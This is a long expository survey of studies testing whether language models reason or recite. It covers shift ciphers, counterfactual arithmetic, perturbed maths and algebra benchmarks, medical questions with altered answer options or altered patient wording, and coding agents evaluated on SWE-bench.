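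The researchers then kept the task the same and varied the answer. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and finally shuffled the words:

| Probability of the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

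GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences from rot-13 when the output was a high-probability sentence, but only 13% when it was a low-probability one. When restoring a reversed list of words to its original order, it scored 97% on high-probability outputs and 53% on low-probability ones. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 encoded 21% of high-probability sentences into rot-13, compared with 11% of low-probability ones.

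The errors also fit the Bayesian account. GPT-4 had partly learned rot-13, and its wrong answers on that cipher were an average of 3.4 single-letter edits from the right ones. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and the answers often had nothing to do with the input. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. If a model has learned almost nothing about how an input relates to its answer, only P(answer) can guide its output, and P(answer) is high for famous quotations.

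Some errors need another explanation. GPT-4 once turned "This decision" into "This decryption", a much less common phrase. McCoy and colleagues attribute the error to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding. Irrelevant sentences in maths problems have a similar effect.

### The same tests on o1

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to answer directly. A chain of thought should reduce the bias, because decoding one letter at a time gives the model much stronger evidence for the right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview in a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

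o1's results on rare tasks were far better. It formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, and on each of the five pairs of tasks it scored about the same on the common and rare versions. But scores close to 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. In the first, every word in the list began with "i", so sorting depended on later letters. o1 then did substantially better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In the second, which involved decoding shifted letters, o1 handled shifts of 13 and 12 equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely.

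The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

For some tasks, o1 reasoned longer on the rare version than on the common one, even where its accuracy didn't differ. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length. The model used far more tokens for acronyms from second letters and for the rarer cipher than for the common versions of those tasks. For the other three pairs, the token counts were almost identical.

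McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the bias could survive in a reasoning model. Each step of the reasoning is predicted text, so it can drift towards common words. Also, if the model compares several lines of reasoning, it may select the one that leads to the most plausible-looking answer. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the reasoning to find out which of these happened.

### Ordinary tasks under changed rules

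Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions with different tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, they took 11 tasks that models did well and changed an assumption behind each to create what they called counterfactual tasks. In one, models had to read Python programs as if list positions started at 1 instead of 0. In another, chess games began with the knights and bishops swapped. In others, models had to work with unusual guitar tunings or draw objects upside down.

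Their simplest example is two-digit addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is 10. Adding 45 and 38 takes two steps:

1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four units. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 4 + 3 + 1 is 8.

The answer is 84. Adding the same digits in base 10 gives 83, so a model that defaults to base 10 will be wrong. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same in both bases.

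A model might also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with easier questions, such as which number follows 38 in base 9 (the answer is 40). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the counterfactual tasks than on the standard ones. So did GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Asking for a chain of thought usually helped but did not close the gap. Providing as many as 16 solved examples did not close it either for arithmetic in bases 9, 11 and 16.

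Added difficulty does not seem to fully explain why models do worse on the changed tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 sums. Base-8 sums should then be harder still, and base 16 requires six extra digit symbols, yet all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Similarly, among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on the one guitarists use most. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for another task, finding a particular note of a tune in a new key, because musicians often find the note in the original key and then convert it, which adds a step.

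The evidence for memorised arithmetic is mixed. GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four. Wu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, because recalling a stored answer takes no more work for a longer sum. But accuracy would also fall more slowly in base 10 if the model were more reliable at each step in that base. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time would solve 98% of two-digit sums and 96% of four-digit sums, ignoring any extra digit in the answer. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time would solve 64% and 41%.

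Most of the counterfactual scores were above chance, and models that did well on the standard tasks tended to do well on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues therefore regard reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. They also suspect that people would cope with the new rules given enough time, but did not test this.

### Small edits that invalidate the method

The new rules in these tasks were explicit, but a small edit to a competition maths problem can make the usual method useless without any warning. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect such changes. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. Simple edits changed the answer but not the method, as the new numbers in GSM-Symbolic do. Hard edits changed just as little of the text but required a different method.

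In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, so each of the 10 consecutive groups has 2 valid orders. That gives 20 valid arrangements out of 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

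| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Drop from simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 21.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 1.8 |

Simple edits did little harm to the two reasoning models in the table. MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in maths, had memorised some of the original problems. It solved 32% of the originals from MATH's public training set but 5% of those from the test set. After simple edits, it solved 7 to 8% of both.

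All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse after hard edits, but the edited problems require more advanced mathematics, so a model that had memorised nothing would also show much of the drop. Errors that carry over methods or assumptions from the original problem are better evidence of memorisation. The researchers examined 20 errors by each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. The 95% confidence interval for o1-mini's share runs from about 19% to 64%. The model got about 60 of the hard versions wrong, so memorisation may have lowered its score by 4 to 14 percentage points.

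The models made these errors on only some attempts at the same problem. In 20 attempts at the seating problem, Claude was right 10 times and reverted to the original problem 3 times. In another example, the original problem asked for every whole number that satisfied an equation, and the hard version asked for the smallest. o1-mini answered the hard version correctly in 15 of 20 attempts, but in the other 5 it found the right numbers and then listed them all.

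Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all models with the simple edits. With the hard edits, it corrected 24 to 40% of the large commercial models' earlier errors but caused nearly as many new ones. The net gain was below 5% for most models. Some of the corrections and new errors may be due to random variation between runs.

Fine-tuned models can apply a problem's usual rule even when the problem explicitly changes it. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the central rule in standard problems and replace it with an invented one. In the published transcripts, fine-tuned models read the new rule and then use the old one. These transcripts are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

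### Algebra under controlled changes

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, removed the words and tested university-level algebra and calculus alone. They started from 100 problems, called seeds, and generated 35,368 variants that were meant to need essentially the same methods. One of their illustrations is the integral

∫x²eˣ dx = eˣ(x² − 2x + 2),

leaving out the constant. Adding a symbol F gives

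∫x²e^(Fx) dx = e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³.

Substituting t = Fx turns the second integral into a multiple of the first, and setting F to 1 recovers the original. Other variants replaced the added symbols with numbers of up to ten digits. A third kind inserted complicated expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(Ax) + cos²(Ax), so the answer stayed the same.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved without running code. The last row is SymPy, an ordinary algebra program.

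| System | Seeds | Added symbols | Added numbers | Disguised 1s | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
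| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

The models averaged 74.6% accuracy on the seeds and 46.8% on the whole benchmark. The three strongest, all reasoning models, scored about 20 points higher than the rest. They kept about 82 to 83% of their seed accuracy, compared with 63% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 58% for DeepSeek-V3. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that robustness may have changed abruptly in these models instead of improving in line with accuracy.

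Most of that advantage comes from the disguised 1s, which make up more than half of the benchmark. On these, DeepSeek-R1 lost 14 points from its seed score and DeepSeek-V3 lost 39. With added symbols, R1 lost 15 points and V3 lost 14, so the reasoning model was no more robust to that change. In the main test of added numbers, R1 lost 17 points and V3 lost 19. R1 had a clear advantage on a further 10,000 variants with two- or three-digit numbers in every slot, where it lost 19 points and V3 lost 30. These results suggest that the advantage of reasoning models is larger on long, cluttered expressions than on less cluttered ones.

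Shalyt and colleagues see the general drop as evidence of memorised patterns, extending the pattern-matching claim about school maths. SymPy's scores are a reason for caution, because the program applies fixed algorithms and has memorised no problems, yet it solved every seed and only 39.2% of the whole benchmark. Its perfect score on the seeds is partly by design, since the researchers used algebra programs to validate them. But the drop still shows that many variants are harder even when memorisation plays no part.

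Other results are harder to explain by difficulty alone. The easiest numerical variants only inserted 1s, which make no mathematical difference. They lengthened some expressions by 3 to 4%, but sometimes cut accuracy by half or more.

The researchers also tested how much contamination could raise the scores by putting the seed problem and its answer in the prompt. On variants that differed from the seed only by inserted 1s, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 2 points, GPT-4o gained 27 and Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, gained 43.5. On harder variants, the gains were 2, 5.1 and 6.8 points respectively, so knowing the original answer helped little when the problem had changed in substance.

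Running code raised GPT-4o's score on the seed problems from 40% to 76%, but did not clearly help o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those two models apparently had difficulty deciding how to simplify a problem, a step SymPy could not do for them.

### Small models trained on letter puzzles

All these studies share a weakness, which is that outsiders don't know what the commercial models saw in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided it by training small models from scratch on artificial data. Each problem applied two operations to a short string of letters, and the model had to write the intermediate result before the answer. One operation was rot-13. The other moved the first letter to the end. These are the possible pairs for the string LAMP:

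| Operations | Intermediate result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, then move | YNZC | NZCY |
| Move, then rot-13 | AMPL | NZCY |
| Move twice | AMPL | MPLA |
| Rot-13 twice | YNZC | LAMP |

The models scored 100% on new strings when their training had included the same pair of operations. When they were trained on three other pairs and tested on "move twice", they scored 0.01%. They wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost never the final answer. This fits a pattern learned in training, where rot-13 always came second if moving a letter came first. Accuracy was zero when the test required an operation absent from training.

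Models could also get the right answer with wrong intermediate steps. After training on "rot-13, then move", they answered every "move, then rot-13" problem correctly but wrote the wrong intermediate step. They had followed the order they were trained on, which gives the same final answer.

Changes of length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to make the length four. Inserting a token did more damage than deleting or replacing one. Noise did the most damage in the letters or the names of the operations, where it can change the problem itself.

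Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Let R_train be a model's average error on its training examples and R_test its expected error on the test data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If B is 1 and Δ is 0.1, the shift can add at most 0.2 to the error. If Δ is 1, the limit rises above the largest error that is possible at all, so it no longer restricts anything. The theorem therefore guarantees good results after small shifts but doesn't predict failure after large ones. A model that had learned the general rule could score 100% at any distance.

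It is doubtful that these findings apply to large models. The main experiments used only two operations, so little in the training data would teach the models that operations can combine freely. A large model's training data contains a huge variety of tasks and combinations. Adding examples of the missing task, equal to about 0.015% of the data, also quickly repaired the failures, so the small models must have already learned most of what they needed. A large training set could easily contain a few examples of almost any task.

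Zhao and colleagues found similar results in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning them on the puzzles. Before fine-tuning, those two models gave random answers. These tests make it less likely that small size alone explains the failures. But fine-tuning on narrow data can teach a narrow habit, as it did when Shaib and colleagues trained models with one sentence template for each subject. The same model might still handle new combinations of skills it learned from broader data. The success of o1 with second-letter acronyms suggests that some models can.

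The experiment is better evidence about chains of thought. Some answers were wrong after correct working, and others were right after wrong working, which shows that the written steps need not be the procedure that produced the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the ambiguity and variety of natural language, and that large models may fail in subtler ways that depend more on the task.

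### Historical ciphers and new proofs

By late 2026, models had solved problems whose answers they could not have memorised. One was a coded 1809 letter to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, which had gone 217 years without a full reading (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026). Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode it in six hours (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). Church supplied only a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, two jobs that usually need different specialists. It worked from a single prompt, and the text was 24 rows of invented symbols (Tyson, *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, 2026). Three years earlier, GPT-4 could not reliably shift letters two places along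 the alphabet, even with exact instructions.

Models have also solved open mathematical problems, for which no text contained the full solution. These results refute the claim that language models only recite, though the models may have combined published methods, as human mathematicians do. The results are consistent with McCoy and colleagues' 2023 prediction that rare tasks would be harder, and with Wu and colleagues' continuum between reasoning and reciting.

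Successes on open problems do not show that models are equally reliable on common and rare versions of a task. News reports cover the successes, so they give no failure rate. A solver can also make many attempts at an open problem and keep the one that passes a check. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, but someone who asks once and cannot check the answer still has a 95% chance of getting a wrong one.

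A long cipher makes it easier to check a key, because a wrong one usually produces nonsense. A model's preference for probable text can help when the key is unknown, since the solver is looking for a key that yields plausible sentences and a model trained on text is good at recognising those. The same preference turned "beige" into "big" when the key was known and the message was odd. It could also introduce small errors into a decoded letter by replacing an unusual name or a clerk's mistake with something more likely.

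Measuring the remaining gap requires pairs of tasks that are equally difficult but differ in how common they are, with several attempts at each. Two papers from 2026 come close to this. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) returned to shift ciphers and used a model to write general instructions for solving them. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. This suggests that part of the old gap arose because models did not apply a procedure that they could follow when given written instructions. But the models tested, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and o3-mini, were far from the newest.

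*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested newer models on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. All six models did better on science and technology, where stable laws often determine the consequences. GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise back to the familiar world less often than it left gaps in the chain of causes, with error rates of 14.5% and 49.3%. Tracing the consequences of even an ordinary change is difficult, so the overall scores don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar premises.

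## Medical questions reworded or given different answer options

Multiple-choice questions that leave out the correct answer are another rare version of a familiar task. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". They argued that a model that truly reasons should do just as well on the changed questions, because the clinical reasoning stays the same.

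### Exam questions without the right answer

An invented question illustrates what the change requires. A healthy two-day-old baby has milia, tiny white bumps on the nose that are harmless and disappear without treatment. What should the doctor do?

| Option | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prescribe an antibiotic cream | Prescribe an antibiotic cream |
| B | Take a skin biopsy | Take a skin biopsy |
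| C | Prescribe a steroid cream | Prescribe a steroid cream |
| D | Reassure the parents | None of the other answers |

A solver who loosely connects milia with reassurance can answer the original question without considering the other options. To answer the altered one, the solver has to be confident that A, B and C are all wrong.

Removing the right answer can also make a question ambiguous. If option C were "Examine the baby again in two weeks", a doctor might reasonably choose it once reassurance was no longer an option. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed "None of the other answers" as correct in 68 of them, which became the test set. The study doesn't report a review by a second clinician, so it can't show how often another clinician would have disagreed.

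All six models wrote a chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

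The two reasoning models lost an average of 12.5 points, and the other four lost an average of 33.8. DeepSeek-R1 answered only six fewer questions correctly, a drop that would be significant in an exact test (p = 0.03) only if none of its answers changed from wrong to right. The drops of the other four models are too large to be due to chance.

Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to people, who would probably lose some accuracy too. A doctor who correctly rejects each wrong option 95% of the time, independently of the others, would reject all three in 86% of questions (0.95³). At 90% per option, the figure would be 73%. A drop like DeepSeek-R1's therefore doesn't show that a model is matching patterns.

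The scores of GPT-4o and Llama are harder to explain this way. With three wrong options left, the models would have to accept each one more than 20% of the time to score as they did. This could happen if a model picks the most plausible option without judging whether any of them is right, or if it has learnt that "none of the above" is usually wrong.

### The same change outside medicine

*LANTERN* helps separate these explanations because it includes a control that Bedi and colleagues lacked. It replaced the correct option with "None of These" in one version of each benchmark and replaced a wrong option with it in another. It tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. The benchmarks included MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories.

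| Benchmark and model | Original | Wrong option replaced | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Phi-4 | 76.9% | 78.2% | 33.8% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.0% | 71.1% | 14.8% |
| MMLU, Gemma-7B | 61.8% | 65.6% | 9.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 59.1% | 58.7% | 20.5% |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 41.3% | 44.9% | 7.6% |
| MuSR, Phi-4 | 50.1% | 56.0% | 31.1% |
| MuSR, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.1% | 19.2% | 66.3% |

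Replacing the right option with "None of These" clearly lowers accuracy outside medicine. On MMLU, Llama and Gemma scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Difficulty alone would push a model towards guessing, so these models must have avoided "None of These". Their scores rose slightly when it replaced a wrong option, which fits this explanation because a model that avoids "None of These" then has fewer wrong options to choose from.

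On MuSR, eight of the 12 models scored higher when the correct option was removed. *LANTERN* attributes this to a bias towards "None of These" in questions with only two or three options. Llama's score rose to 66.3% when "None of These" was right and fell to 19.2% when it was wrong, which shows this bias rather than an improvement in ruling out answers.

*LANTERN* does not report an expert check of the altered questions, and some probably still had a defensible answer. But even if a third of them were faulty, as in Bedi and colleagues' sample, a perfect solver would score about 67%, twice Phi-4's score on MMLU. Part of the drop on medical questions therefore probably comes from a general reluctance to choose "none". That reluctance could still matter in a clinic if software has a model choose from a list of diagnoses that omits the right one.

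### Changing how a patient writes

Patients make typing errors and differ in tone when they write to doctors. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether such features change a model's advice. They used 61 invented messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, after excluding conditions that affect only one sex.

The researchers made nine changes to each message. Simple programs added typos, spaces and exclamation marks or changed the capitalization, and Llama-3-8B changed the tone and the references to gender. GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered the messages. Llama-3-8B labeled whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinician or to get a test or other resource.

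The table shows the results for managing at home. Each figure is the increase in percentage points over the rate when the unaltered message was submitted again, which subtracts ordinary variation between replies. The researchers identified wrong reductions in care by comparing the advice with clinicians' answers, which were available for most of the messages.

| Change | Example or rule | Advice changed | Care reduced | Care wrongly reduced |
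|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | "Oh god, I've developed a rash" | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | "I think I've developed a rash" | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | "Female" becomes "male" | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | "She" becomes "they" | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | Replace full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | At 1.5% of positions | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
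| Lower case | Whole message | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | Whole message | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The effects on the other two questions were smaller. The rate of wrongly failing to recommend a visit rose by 1.1 to 3.6 points, and the rate of wrongly withholding a test or other resource rose by at most 2.3 points.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home, but in the paper that range refers to changes in either direction. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other changes must have offset the harmful ones. Gourabathina and colleagues argue that average accuracy does not show the danger, because wrongly keeping a sick patient at home is worse than arranging an unnecessary visit.

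Tone can carry clinical information. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" is less sure of having one, and distress can be a sign of how severe a symptom is. Changing the patient's gender can also matter, because many illnesses are more common in one sex. Capitalization carries no such information, but writing the whole message in lower case led models to wrongly recommend less care more often than an uncertain tone did.

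An appendix casts some doubt on the size of the effects. The researchers repeated the test with the models' random sampling turned off and report that 24% of recommendations changed. They assumed that none would have changed without an edit, but their table lists 24% as the rate for the unaltered messages. For advice to manage at home, the table gives 24.8% for typos and 32.5% for swapped gender. If the table is right, typos added less than 1 percentage point and swapping gender added 8.5.

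In a separate test, the models had to name the illness in 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Seven of the nine changes lowered accuracy by between 5.2 and 9.1 points, whether the model read a full case description, a conversation or a summary. The average loss was about the same in long conversations (7.6 points) as with full descriptions (7.5), although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as worse in conversation. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy about as much as writing in capitals. Losses this similar could mean that the models react to any edit, or they could come from some difference between the original run and all the others, as with GPT-5's results on Brittlebench.

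### Differences between women and men

The changes affected advice to women more than advice to men. After the researchers added spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. Under most of the changes, the models also failed to recommend a needed visit more often for women than for men. Several changes altered advice about managing at home more often for men, but the models were more likely to wrongly tell women to stay at home.

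The published examples make the result for extra spaces hard to interpret. The original patient is a 51-year-old woman with melanoma. In the version with extra spaces, the word "male" appears twice in the middle of her message, and in the version with gender removed, her record lists her as "male". These could be typesetting errors, but if the models received this text, both changes also gave them false information about the patient.

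Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender cues and asked each model to classify the patient as male or female. The most accurate model was right only 55% of the time, but the quality of the advice still differed between patients a model classified as female and those it classified as male. The researchers conclude that a model's perception of gender is key to understanding its bias. However, the apparent urgency of a case could also have influenced the classification. Among the cancer patients, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of those it classified as female, which would happen if it tended to classify patients as male when their cases looked urgent.

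### Comparison with clinicians

Clinicians in the first study answered only the original messages. MIT News reported that the researchers' follow-up work found that the same changes do not affect clinicians' accuracy. It was apparently referring to an experiment in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which gave altered cases to people as well as models. But that experiment didn't measure accuracy, and it didn't test typos or changes to spacing and capitalization. The 36 people it called clinicians were medical students.

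Three students read each of 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers compared the stability of the students' and the models' advice using mutual information, which measures how well the advice on an original case predicts the advice on the altered one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) ln(P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))),

where a is the advice on the original, b is the advice on the altered version, and the sum covers every combination of yes and no. The students had higher mutual information than the models on nearly every measure when gender or tone changed. The researchers concluded that people are less sensitive to these changes.

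Mutual information is unsuitable for models that almost always give the same advice, as these did. A model that told 3% of patients to manage at home and never changed its advice would have a mutual information of 0.13. A student who gave that advice to 40% of patients and changed the advice for 20% of all patients, equally often in each direction, would score higher, at 0.18, despite being less consistent. The result may therefore reflect how rarely the models recommended managing at home, which the students did about 37% more often.

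In another part of the experiment, GPT-4 turned written cases into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarised the patient's answers. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading the summaries than after reading the original cases, while the models' average advice barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms. If so, the students were right to change their advice, and the models' stability was not an advantage.

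### High scores on simulated cases

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer systems are much better at diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, like a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented the results as a step towards that goal.

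| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The figures for physicians without reference materials come from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. According to a Ukrainian report, Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the system got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from stronger underlying models. The comparison exaggerates the system's advantage over hospital care because the physicians worked alone, while specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult.

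MAI-DxO had to gather information and name a disease without choosing from a list, so its score is good evidence that AI systems can do well in medicine without recognising a familiar option. Some of the journal's cases could have been in the models' training data, but that is less likely for the emergency department cases, on which the system did almost as well.

A high average score is weak evidence of stability, because answers that change from right to wrong are offset by answers that change from wrong to right. A system that scores 83% on each of two wordings could change its answers to anywhere from zero to 34% of the questions.

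A patient's message also contains less information than a written case. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that exam questions supply facts that a doctor would have to collect by asking questions and ordering tests. MAI-DxO collected such facts itself, but from cases that doctors had already investigated and written up. A real patient may forget a symptom or not know that it matters. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability* reports that every model in one set of tests became less accurate when details were missing. The largest losses came from removing physical examination findings and test results, which a patient writing from home usually doesn't have.

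The mix of patients also differs. The journal's difficult cases all have a diagnosis to find, while many people who write to a clinic need no treatment. If 20 of 1,000 patients need urgent care, a system that flags 95% of them and 10% of the rest will flag 19 urgent patients and 98 others. A benchmark of only seriously ill patients can measure the 95% but not the 10%. Missing the false alarm rate matters because the models in the MedPerturb experiment were already more inclined than the students to order tests and other resources.

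Studies from 2026 that used less tidy material have had mixed results. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a test on emergency department records from Beth Israel, a hospital in Boston. At stages from first assessment to admission, the model outperformed two experienced physicians who had the same limited information. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said that the model worked with "messy real-world data". This is stronger evidence of robustness than a score on edited cases, but the emergency department records were written by hospital staff, who know which details matter.

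The results were much worse when the descriptions resembled patients' own questions. In a study by Mahdi and colleagues, covered in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, subtle changes in a description greatly changed a chatbot's response. The researchers judged that none of the models they tested was ready for direct patient care.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that Microsoft's simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel on a study of real patients in the emergency department and other parts of the hospital.

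## Coding agents on unfamiliar repositories and informal requests

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, such as one to search files or run a program, and reads the result before choosing the next. Like MAI-DxO, it can gather evidence before it answers. This could make it less brittle than a model that answers once, because an error message may reveal a misunderstanding.

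### How SWE-bench works

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the standard test of this ability. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. For each problem, the agent receives an issue (a bug report or feature request that someone once filed) and the project's repository, meaning all its files, as it stood before the developers dealt with the issue. The agent then edits the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that decide whether the edit succeeded:

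- tests that fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which detect damage to other features

The agent never sees these tests, and its code has to pass all of them. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. OpenAI then had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of that set, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

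Everyday programming differs from the benchmark in at least three ways:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | One of 12 well-known public projects | Often private code |
| Date of the problem | 2023 or earlier | Often later than the model's training data |
| Request | Usually a detailed, formal report | Usually casual, with few details |

### Naming the faulty file without the code

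*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models remember the benchmark. It gave ten models a repository's name and an issue's text, but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. An answer counted as correct if the developers' own fix had changed that file. The repositories in SWE-bench Verified average 764 Python files, so a random guess would almost always be wrong. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the issues.

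The researchers repeated the test on other issues. The last two columns of this table average the scores of all ten models, and the final column leaves out issues that contain a file path or an import statement.

| Source of the issues | Issues | o3 | All models | All models, no path given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
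| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |
| C# projects | 75 | 30% | 25% | 12% |

A model that isn't shown the code can get a file's path only from the issue or from its training data. About 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified mention the path, and others include a line such as "from sklearn import linear_model", which points to a folder. Removing these issues lowered the scores, but models still scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than on newer issues and other projects, and the gap grew slightly.

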